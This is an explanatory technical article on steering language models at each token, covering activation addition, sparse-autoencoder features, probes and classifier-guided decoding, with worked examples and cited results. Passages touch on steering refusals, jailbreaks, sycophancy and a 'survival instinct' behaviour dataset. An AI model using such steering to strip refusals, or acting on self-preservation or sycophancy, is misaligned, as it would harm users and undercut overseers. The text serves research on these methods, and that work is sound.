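# Steering language models toward concepts at every token, and its side effects

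## How a model chooses each token, and where that choice can be steered

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text from everything before it. Per-token steering means intervening at each step to shift that prediction toward a chosen concept, without changing the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). The concept can be a topic, a tone or a behaviour. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) pushed models toward talk of weddings, toward positive sentiment and away from toxic language. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) lists later uses on refusals, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

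Most of this work uses one of three methods. Activation addition adds a vector to the model's internal state. Classifier-guided decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the text will have some attribute. Contrastive decoding scores candidates by the difference between two predictions. None of these methods requires retraining, and an operator can switch any of them off between requests. All three change the probabilities used to choose the next token.

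### From text to probabilities

Models read and write tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it; English tokens mostly match words, while a German title of 12 words in their example takes 27 tokens. At each step the network computes one real number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

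p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ exp(u_w′)

where u_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the words "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits matter, because a constant added to all of them cancels in the division.

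A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Most systems sample with a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. Like steering, temperature acts at every step, but it sharpens or flattens the whole distribution regardless of what the tokens mean. The chosen token is then added to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text.

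Three quantities measure how good or how altered a set of predictions is:

- Cross-entropy is the average, over the tokens of a real text, of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower means better prediction, though a low value does not guarantee good prose.
- KL divergence, Σ q(w) log(q(w)/p(w)), measures how far a distribution q has moved from a distribution p, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

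### Inside the network

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing logits lies a stack of layers. The standard design, the transformer, keeps one vector for each token position and passes it up the stack. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update in two steps, leaving out the normalisation that real models apply along the way:

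x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from earlier token positions, and the feedforward block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding to get the logits.

The stream is a convenient place to intervene because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. As Elhage and colleagues point out, information written into the stream therefore stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A vector added by hand at a middle layer continues toward the logits much as a layer's own output would. It also affects later positions, because attention carries information from the altered position to them.

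### Base models, instruction-tuned models and refusals

Training on next-token prediction alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions paired with suitable responses produces an instruction-tuned model. Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which the model learns to produce the better of two answers. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred answer calls it a felony and declines, while the rejected one begins with fake expense reports.

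The preferred answer there is a refusal, a reply that declines the user's request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model that would ordinarily refuse. Both matter for steering because refusal is one of the behaviours researchers steer most often, and its accidental loss does the most damage.

### The common form

Most per-token steering fits, exactly or approximately, a single equation:

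new log-probability of w = old log-probability of w + λ × score(w) − log Z

The score measures how well each candidate token serves the concept. The steering strength λ (usually written α in the literature on vectors) sets how much the score counts. Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. In practice, this means adding λ × score to each token's logit and applying the softmax as before.

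Take λ = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Only C expresses the concept, so its score is 1 and the others' scores are 0.

| Token | Logit | Probability | λ × score | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 2 | 0.422 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 1 | 0.155 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 2 | 2 | 0.422 |

Log Z is 0.454. C is now as likely as A, but A is still e (about 2.72) times as likely as B, because tokens with equal scores keep their ratio. The odds of C (its probability divided by that of everything else) have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.39 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the text actually continues with A, the cross-entropy on that token has risen from 0.41 to 0.86.

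The effect of a given push depends on how likely the token already was. Had C begun with a logit of −5, the same addition of 2 would have raised its probability from 0.07% to 0.5%, and a reader would seldom notice the difference. A fixed strength can therefore be overwhelming in a context that already partly suits the concept and nearly invisible in one that does not.

Besides being convenient, the exponential form gives the distribution with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation algorithms, gives the solution for whole texts, which is to multiply each text's original probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalise. For a single token, this is the equation above with λ = 1/β. So λ sets how strongly the distribution favours the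 concept over staying close to what the model would have written anyway.

### Where the score comes from

Activation addition assigns scores to tokens indirectly, by adding αv to the hidden state h. The steering vector v is typically the difference between the model's average hidden states on texts with and without the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the logits are Wh, where W is the unembedding matrix. Steering changes the logits to W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so the entries of Wv are the token scores. The earlier example corresponds to h = (2, 1, 0), α = 2 and v = (0, 0, 1), with each token's logit equal to one coordinate of the hidden state.

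In a real transformer, the equation is only approximate. Steering usually adds the vector at a middle layer, which changes the input to every later layer and so changes their outputs. A normalisation step then rescales the result before the unembedding. Taimeskhanov and colleagues include a remainder term in the steered logits for the later layers' responses, and this term also depends on α. Doubling α therefore need not double the change in any logit, and the effective scores vary with context. Running the model with and without the vector and subtracting the log-probabilities gives these scores, but they are not known in advance.

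Classifier-guided decoding follows the equation more closely. The score is the log of a classifier's probability that the text will have the attribute if it continues with token w. A classifier that gave 0.1 after A or B and 0.739 after C would reproduce the example at λ = 1. Log 0.739 exceeds log 0.1 by 2, and the log 0.1 common to all three scores cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

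In contrastive decoding, the score is the difference between two log-probabilities, one from a prediction that leans toward the concept and one from a prediction that leans away from it. The two predictions may come from separate models or from one model under two prompts. Welleck and colleagues describe a version called DExperts, which multiplies the main model's probability by the ratio of the two predictions raised to the power λ. If the first prediction gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422 and the second gave 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, C's score would again be 2 higher than the others.

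What an operator needs and what can go wrong both depend on these origins. Activation addition requires access to the model's internals, whereas the other two can work from its output probabilities and a second predictor. A vector may carry more than its intended concept, and a classifier can be wrong.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and picking the best answer

Like steering, prompting leaves the weights unchanged. It changes the context, which changes the activations, and the model then generates without further intervention. The two techniques are closely related. Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, altering the vector of one existing token makes an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) produce exactly the output that an added prompt token would have caused. The proof covers a single head with the rest of the context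 held fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent over a whole generated answer.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new data, so the change applies to every later request until someone swaps the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of fine-tuning, has the same tilted target distribution as the KL-penalised problem above, but over complete answers. Its optimisation is done once, during training.

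Best-of-n selection leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The model writes n complete answers, a scoring function rates them, and the user sees the highest-rated one. An advantage is that the scoring function rates finished text, while a per-token method must score an incomplete answer. But selection can only find answers the model already produces. If 9% of answers have the wanted property, ten samples contain at least one such answer about 61% of the time. If one in a million does, ten samples will almost never contain one. Steering can make rare text common, which makes it useful but also accounts for much of its risk.

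### Why small pushes compound

Suppose each of the next five steps offered the tokens A, B and C with the logits from the example, and no step influenced another. Repeating the choice five times would raise the probability that C appears at least once to 0.38 without steering and 0.94 with it.

In a real model, steps influence one another because each token becomes context for the next. Suppose each C in the text raises the model's own logit for another C by 1, as a mention of a bride makes "groom" more likely. The steered probability of another C then rises from 0.422 to 0.665 after the first C and to 0.844 after the second, though the push stays at 2. If the operator switches steering off after the first C, the probability of another is still 0.212, more than double the original 0.090. Divergence also accumulates. At 0.39 nats per step, the divergence between the two distributions over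 whole answers reaches 39 nats after 100 steps.

Zhu and Zhu show that steering a single token can affect many later ones. In one example, a user asks for the synthesis steps of an opioid. Steering only the hidden state of the last prompt token makes the model generate "Sorry" and then continue with a refusal. Across five tasks and four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering one token or five often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general ability. Steering briefly at the start also changed how models formatted a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some settings. The effect may persist through the altered internal states that later tokens attend to, or through the generated words themselves, but the experiments do not separate the two.

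This result conflicts with the usual practice of steering at every token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) treats intervention at every step as typically necessary for activation steering to work, and reports that it takes about 15 milliseconds per token, against 10 for the unmodified model, on one graphics processor handling a single request. The paper instead proposes editing the stored attention data from the prompt once, which adds almost no time. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reduces the steering strength as generation proceeds, so that the vector sets the initial path of a multi-step solution and the model's own predictions guide the rest.

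## Activation addition along a concept direction

Activation addition replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, so its success depends mostly on finding a good vector v. Researchers expect one to exist because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its space of hidden states. If formality has such a direction, moving a hidden state along it should make the text more formal, whatever the text is about.

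### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than large language models. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". For language models, much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that score a hidden state by its dot product with a weight vector w. Researchers have trained probes that detect sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Turner and colleagues regard successful steering as stronger evidence than probing, because a change in the output shows that later layers use the information.

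Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts correspond approximately to directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. For steering, the same direction also has to work across contexts, and moving farther along it has to strengthen the concept, ideally without changing other concepts.

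The hypothesis fails for a given concept if a direction estimated on news articles has no effect in conversation, or if a longer step produces a different kind of content instead of more of the same. Braun cites experiments on recurrent networks and small language models in which vectors pointing the same way represented different classes depending on their length. Braun judges the strong version of the hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because a few good directions make it true, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular concept has one, so an operator has to test each concept.

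### ActAdd: a vector from two prompts

Turner and colleagues introduced the simplest way to get a vector, which they named ActAdd. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write two short prompts that differ in the concept, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream as it enters a chosen layer.
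3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, which leaves one difference vector for each token position.
4. Multiply the differences by a coefficient α.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the chosen layer and add the scaled differences to the first few positions.
6. Let the remaining layers run, and generate text as usual.

The original method therefore alters only the start of the prompt, and the change affects later tokens through attention. ActAdd needs no training data beyond the two prompts and no gradient computation, but the user has to choose the layer and the coefficient. Turner and colleagues usually searched over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20.

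Adding the Love–Hate vector made the model continue a prompt beginning "I hate you because" as a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues tried several prompt pairs and printed the most compelling of three completions, so such examples show the method at its best. Their measurements are more informative. On GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. It also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings and barely changed its predictions on other sentences.

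In the sentiment task, the model had to continue a film review in the opposite mood. Steering raised the success rate for negative-to-positive continuations from 42% to 67% on LLaMA-3-8B and from 45% to 56% on OPT, an older model. For positive-to-negative continuations, the rate rose from 14% to 27% on LLaMA-3 and from 18% to 43% on OPT. The steered text was less fluent in every case. On prompts likely to draw out toxic language, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, but only from 0.114 to 0.108 for LLaMA-3, which was less toxic to begin with.

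To test whether steering preserved the model's abilities, Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector while the model completed factual sentences from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The correct word appeared among the model's top guesses about as often as without steering. The result was encouraging for 2023, but they tested only one topic vector and only recall, not reasoning, so it does not establish that vectors in general are harmless.

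### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair of prompts differs in more than the intended concept. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they usually appear in, and the subtraction keeps all of that. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over many pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

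Here h_i⁺ is the hidden state for the i-th text with the behaviour, and h_i⁻ is the one for its counterpart without it. The two texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter that follows it. For example, one question offers ten dollars now or a hundred in a week, and the impatient answer counts as showing the behaviour. The method records the hidden state at the answer letter. The wording of the question largely cancels in the difference between the two states. If the impatient answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the effect of the letter averages out too.

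Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates and the concept is formality. Three pairs of texts give these states:

| Pair | Formal text | Informal text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The steering vector is (3, 1), the mean of the differences, which equals the difference of the means. The model then processes a new informal text whose hidden state is (1, 2). With α = 0.5, the state becomes (2.5, 2.5). With α = 1, it becomes (4, 3), and its first coordinate equals the average first coordinate for formal texts.

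Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the constant vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. The proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of points minimises the average squared distance to them. In the example, the remaining squared distances are 1, 1 and 0. However, the theorem is about hidden states, and how a shifted state affects the text depends on the layers above it.

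Braun tested how many pairs are enough by measuring the cosine similarity between vectors built from subsets of the data and a vector built from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most behaviours, 150 pairs gave a similarity above 0.95.

Some concepts, such as the fantasy genre, have no obvious opposite to subtract. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* that steering with only the average hidden state of a collection of fantasy stories works badly, because hidden states share a large common offset b. The average over the stories is roughly αf + b, where f is the wanted direction. Mean-centring subtracts the average hidden state over ordinary text, which is approximately b, and leaves roughly αf.

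Jorgensen and colleagues checked which tokens each vector pointed toward in GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed toward the same words, such as "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy vector pointed toward "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". They also steered GPT-J-6B to perform simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer, but it did not help at every layer.

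### Probes, sparse autoencoders and trained vectors

A linear probe's weights can also serve as a steering vector. Training a logistic regression to tell formal from informal hidden states yields a vector w perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, and an operator can add αw. In Im and Li's comparison, a probe trained this way pointed in roughly the same direction as the mean difference but was much shorter, so it shifted the hidden states less. They also tested the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which the differences vary most. This is a poor choice when the differences are similar across pairs. If every difference were exactly (3, 1), there would be no variation and so no principal component, even though (3, 1) would clearly be the right vector.

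Sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

The encoder computes the activations f_i(x), nearly all of which are zero for any one token. The decoder holds the vectors d_i. Each activation and its vector form a feature, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that activate it. To steer, they add αd_i to the hidden state.

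In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed its activation at ten times the highest value they had observed, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. Fixing an activation at a given value is equivalent to adding whatever multiple of d_i is needed to reach that value, so the amount added varies from token to token.

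Few features steer this cleanly. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a Gemma-2-2B feature that is active on the names of months, but adding its vector makes the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is likely to come next. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) generalises the point by scoring features separately for how well they match the input and how strongly they drive the output. Features with high output scores steer much better, and those with high input scores are often ineffective even when they look relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not select the best ones for steering.

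Chalnev and colleagues' remedy, SAE-targeted steering, starts from measured effects:

1. Steer the model with a vector x, generate text, and use the autoencoder to measure how much each feature's average activation has changed.
2. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors and fit a linear formula, y = xM + b, that predicts the changes y from the vector x.
3. To target feature j, take the column of M for that feature, which is the direction that raises it fastest, and subtract the direction that raises the features in b. The features in b are those that change whichever vector is used.

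The method scored higher on average than the mean difference or the raw feature vector. When the topic was London, neither of those standard vectors made the model mention the city at any strength. The targeted vector did, and it scored 0.54 on a scale that multiplies relevance by coherence, while the other two scored 0.05 and 0.01. Standard methods can therefore miss a direction that exists, so the failure of one vector is weak evidence that a concept has no direction.

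The most direct way to find a vector is to train it by gradient descent. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only v to make a target text more likely. Braun describes early work by Subramani and colleagues (2022) that started from random vectors and trained them until GPT-2 reproduced chosen sentences almost perfectly. Later methods train one vector to make answers with a behaviour more likely relative to answers without it. Training optimizes the vector for its effect on the output, whereas the mean difference and the probe are derived only from the model's hidden states. However, each vector needs its own training run and may fit the wording of the examples along with the concept.

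### Where to add the vector, and how far to push

Most researchers steer at a layer near the middle of the network. Im and Li found that steering performance on Llama 2-7B rose up to about layer 13 of 32 and then fell, and that steering the residual stream worked better than steering other points within a layer. The best layer depends on the concept, though. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48 and had some effect even at the first layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes choosing the layer by measuring how well a concept aligns with the model's output projection at each layer, instead of defaulting to the middle. Across 24 families of concepts, scores computed on Gemma had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the effect of steering on two other models.

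**Tokens.** ActAdd changes activations at the first prompt tokens, while Jorgensen and colleagues change only those at the final position. Contrastive activation addition steers every position after the user's prompt. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does the same, starting where the assistant's reply begins, with a vector extracted at the position that carries the answer. Leaving the prompt unsteered preserves how the model interprets the question, at least until the steered output becomes part of the context.

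The same α can have a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much hidden states vary among texts of the same class. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so typical standard deviations differ by a factor of several hundred. They therefore add a‖h‖w, where w has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the current hidden state. With a = 0.1, a state of length 20 moves by 2 and a state of length 500 moves by 50. Chalnev and colleagues instead choose α separately for each vector, raising it until the model's cross-entropy has grown by 0.5. The strength needed varies especially widely among vectors from sparse autoencoders. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, could partly predict which features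 would be hard to steer from how crowded the autoencoder's dictionary is around them, though less well in deep layers.

**Fixed or variable strength.** A fixed push is the same size however much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) identifies this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition. In the formality example, adding (3, 1) moves the average informal state from (1, 1) to (4, 2), as intended, but it also moves the average formal state from (4, 2) to (7, 3), well beyond any state in the data.

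Im and Li steered toward a behaviour on test questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer showing it. The mean-difference vector lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours they tested. The drop was 7 percentage points for the least affected behaviour, 34 for refusal and 53 for survival instinct. The shorter vector from the probe raised the probability on the same questions by 1 to 12 points. Over all questions, the mean-difference vector was still the most effective of the four they compared, because it helped so much where the behaviour was missing, so an average score over a test set can hide serious damage to the cases that needed no steering.

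One response is to set the component along v to a target value instead of adding to it, which would bring the informal and the formal state to the same place along that direction. Another is a gate, a factor g(h) between 0 and 1 that multiplies the push:

h → h + α g(h) v

A probe is commonly used as the gate. If the operator evaluates it at every token, the push can stop once the text expresses the concept and resume if the text drifts away. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes a method that steers only when a probe's reading is outside the target range, and only as strongly as that reading requires. Between 54% and 83% of cases needed a push, depending on the task. The median strength was between about 4 and 12, but the largest was 249. The near-perfect success rate reported for this test is based on the probe's own reading after the push, which a vector built from that probe's weights can be expected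 to change.

Sadeghi and Becker tried a gate on a more practical problem, getting models to admit ignorance. They steered three models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Without a gate, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. They then steered only on questions that a probe had flagged as ones the model couldn't answer correctly. This preserved correct answers, but only one of the three models, Qwen3.5-9B, also kept enough of the benefit to meet the standard they had set in advance.

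### When the training examples disagree

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence against simple concept directions. They tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one trait or attitude of an AI assistant. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, and compared this difference with and without steering.

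Steering moved the model in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction on about a third of individual questions. That share ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst, and 50% is about what a random vector would produce. An operator who looked only at the average would miss these reversals, although the count includes tiny movements and so overstates how often a user would notice them.

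Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No type clearly beat the others, and a dataset that was hard to steer with one type was usually hard to steer with the rest. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions when they came from different prompt types, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular.

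This fits poorly with the idea that each behaviour has one direction, since good estimates of the same thing should resemble each other. Braun offers a partial explanation. Some prompt types record the hidden state just before the model chooses an answer letter and others just after, and the network computes different things at those two points. Vectors from closely related prompt types agreed better, at 0.61 to 0.86.

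Agreement among the training examples, however, predicted success well. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ pointed in similar directions. To see why, suppose the three differences in the formality example had instead been (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), because the large movements along the first coordinate cancel. This mean vector has length 1, although the differences have an average length of 2.4. Adding it changes nothing along the first coordinate, where two of the three pairs differed most.

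Braun found the same pattern in the real data. The differences were about twice as long as their mean for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The spread of the lengths was similar for all behaviours, so a badly chosen α does not explain the failures. More likely, some behaviours have no single direction that suits every question. The check takes little compute because it needs only the activations already recorded to build the vector, and an operator can run it before steering anything. The evidence covers only one model from 2023 and questions with two possible answers, so the pattern may not hold in the same form for long free text.

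### Why a direction that detects a concept may not produce it

Detecting a concept and steering toward it need different things from a direction. To separate texts with the concept from texts without it, a good detector avoids coordinates where hidden states vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Such variation matters much less for steering, where the vector needs to change the hidden state so that later layers produce the wanted words.

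The mean difference and the best detector can point in different directions even in two dimensions. The means in the formality example are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is (3, 1). Suppose that in a larger sample with the same means, each class has a variance of 9 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, with no correlation between them. The Fisher discriminant, the classical best detector, divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance. This gives (3/9, 1/1), which points along (1, 3). If the classes follow normal distributions, this detector ranks a random formal text above a random informal one 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the mean difference.

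Suppose the later layers produce formal words in proportion to the first coordinate. A step of length 1 along the mean difference raises that coordinate by 0.95, compared with only 0.32 for the same step along the better detector. If the later layers used the second coordinate instead, the detector would steer better, so the geometry alone does not determine which vector to use.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions that runs from one extreme to the other:

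w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of hidden states within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best detector, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the example, λ = 3 gives the halfway direction (1, 1). The strength for each direction was set so that the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences changed by the same KL divergence. This kept any direction from scoring better just because it was applied more strongly.

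For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best detector did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts for probing and steering matched. For "unknown", the best directions for steering and detection were harder to tell apart. In most pairs of models, detectors also transferred better than steering vectors, although nine of the twelve comparisons were too close to classify by the criteria fixed beforehand.

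Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain the gap by looking at what a small push does to the output. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. To a first approximation, a push of size α changes that probability by

α × σ(s) × σ(r) × corr(s, r)

where s lists how much each token's logit changes per unit of push, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the later layers react to the direction at all. Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept, and it is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already nearly certain. Alignment is whether the reaction favours the right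 tokens.

In the earlier three-token example, the tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and only C expressed the concept. A vector that raises C's logit by 1 per unit of push has σ(s) = σ(r) = 0.286 and a correlation of 1, so it raises C's probability at a rate of 0.082. A vector that raises A's logit by the same amount has more capacity (σ(s) = 0.472), but its correlation with the concept is −0.44, so it lowers C's probability at a rate of 0.060. A probe could find either vector if both tracked the concept in the training texts.

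Across 50 concepts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering toward a concept suppressed it. The later layers were sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Mean-difference vectors had 26% more capacity than probe vectors of the same length, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's result. Steering can also fail when a concept is encoded nonlinearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes concepts that a more flexible classifier can read from the hidden state but that do not line up with the output projection, and mean-difference vectors fail for these concepts.

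The sensitive directions also changed from one context to the next, as did the direction that best promoted a given concept. This conflicts with the requirement that one direction work in every context, and may explain why a vector that works on most questions can backfire on others. Shafran and Geva partly fixed the problem by training probes only within the sensitive part of the space. The median effect of steering rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by 3%.

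## Classifier-guided decoding toward a predicted attribute

In classifier-guided decoding, a classifier scores every candidate token in the context where it would appear. This avoids a problem with steering vectors, which operators usually fix before generation starts even though the direction that best promotes a concept changes with context.

### Deriving the rule

Let x be the text so far, w a candidate for the next token and a the wanted attribute, such as formality. The model supplies P(w | x), while steering calls for P(w | x, a), the probability of w given that the text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

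P(w | x, a) = P(w | x) × P(a | x, w) / P(a | x)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so we can just multiply the other two terms and rescale the products to sum to one. This is the general steering equation with λ = 1, Z = P(a | x), and the log of the classifier's estimate of P(a | x, w) as the score.

If the classifier were exact, following the rule at every step would be equivalent to sampling complete texts from the model and discarding those without the attribute. P(a | x, w) at one step is the denominator at the next, so these terms cancel when the steps are multiplied, leaving P(text) × P(a | text) / P(a).

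Take the base probabilities from the earlier example, with classifier values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Token | Base probability | Classifier value | Product | New probability | With the classifier term cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.0665 | 0.246 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0.454 | 0.316 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.9 | 0.0810 | 0.300 | 0.677 |

The products add up to 0.27, the chance that the text would have had the attribute without steering. Steering only this token raises that chance to 0.52. B becomes the most likely token even though the classifier scores C higher, because B was almost three times as likely as C before steering.

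Operators can strengthen the effect by raising the classifier term to a power, which is the same as increasing λ. Cubing it puts C well ahead, almost eliminates A, and increases the KL divergence from the base distribution from 0.40 to 1.42 nats. The result is no longer what the model would write given the attribute, and is closer to what it would write if three independent judges all had to find the attribute present. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) avoids the exponent for this reason, but many other methods use one.

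Only the ratios between classifier values matter, so Bayes' rule can steer only weakly when the aim is to avoid something. If a classifier puts the chance of toxicity at 1% after one token and 20% after another, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by 0.99 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.2. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) instead divides by the toxicity estimate raised to a power, which gives a ratio of 20 when the power is 1. This departs further from Bayes' rule, but in the paper's tests on GPT-2 it reduced toxicity more and gave lower perplexity.

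### Why the classifier must predict the finished text

A restaurant review that begins "The food was" is neither positive nor negative yet. The classifier value in Bayes' rule refers to what the review will turn out to be, so computing it exactly means considering every way the text could continue:

P(a | x, w) = Σ P(c | x, w) × P(a | x, w, c)

The sum runs over all continuations c. A value of 0.5 for token B could mean that half of the continuations, weighted by probability, have the attribute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions left, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations, so practical methods have to approximate the sum.

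Poetry illustrates the difference between judging the text so far and predicting the finished text. Yang and Klein asked GPT-2 for a second line that rhymed with "fear" and had exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, their method chose "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear". A classifier that checked only the words so far would have had no reason to prefer "pretty".

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) computes the sum exactly, but for a simpler model trained to imitate the language model. This is a hidden Markov model, which produces each token from one of a limited set of hidden states, so the future depends on the past only through the current state. The classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights over the whole text. Before generation begins, a recursion that starts at the last position computes the expected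 product for every state without listing any continuations. For instance, if there were only one state, and 2% of the tokens it produced had weight 0 and the rest had weight 1, the chance of ten more acceptable tokens would be 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

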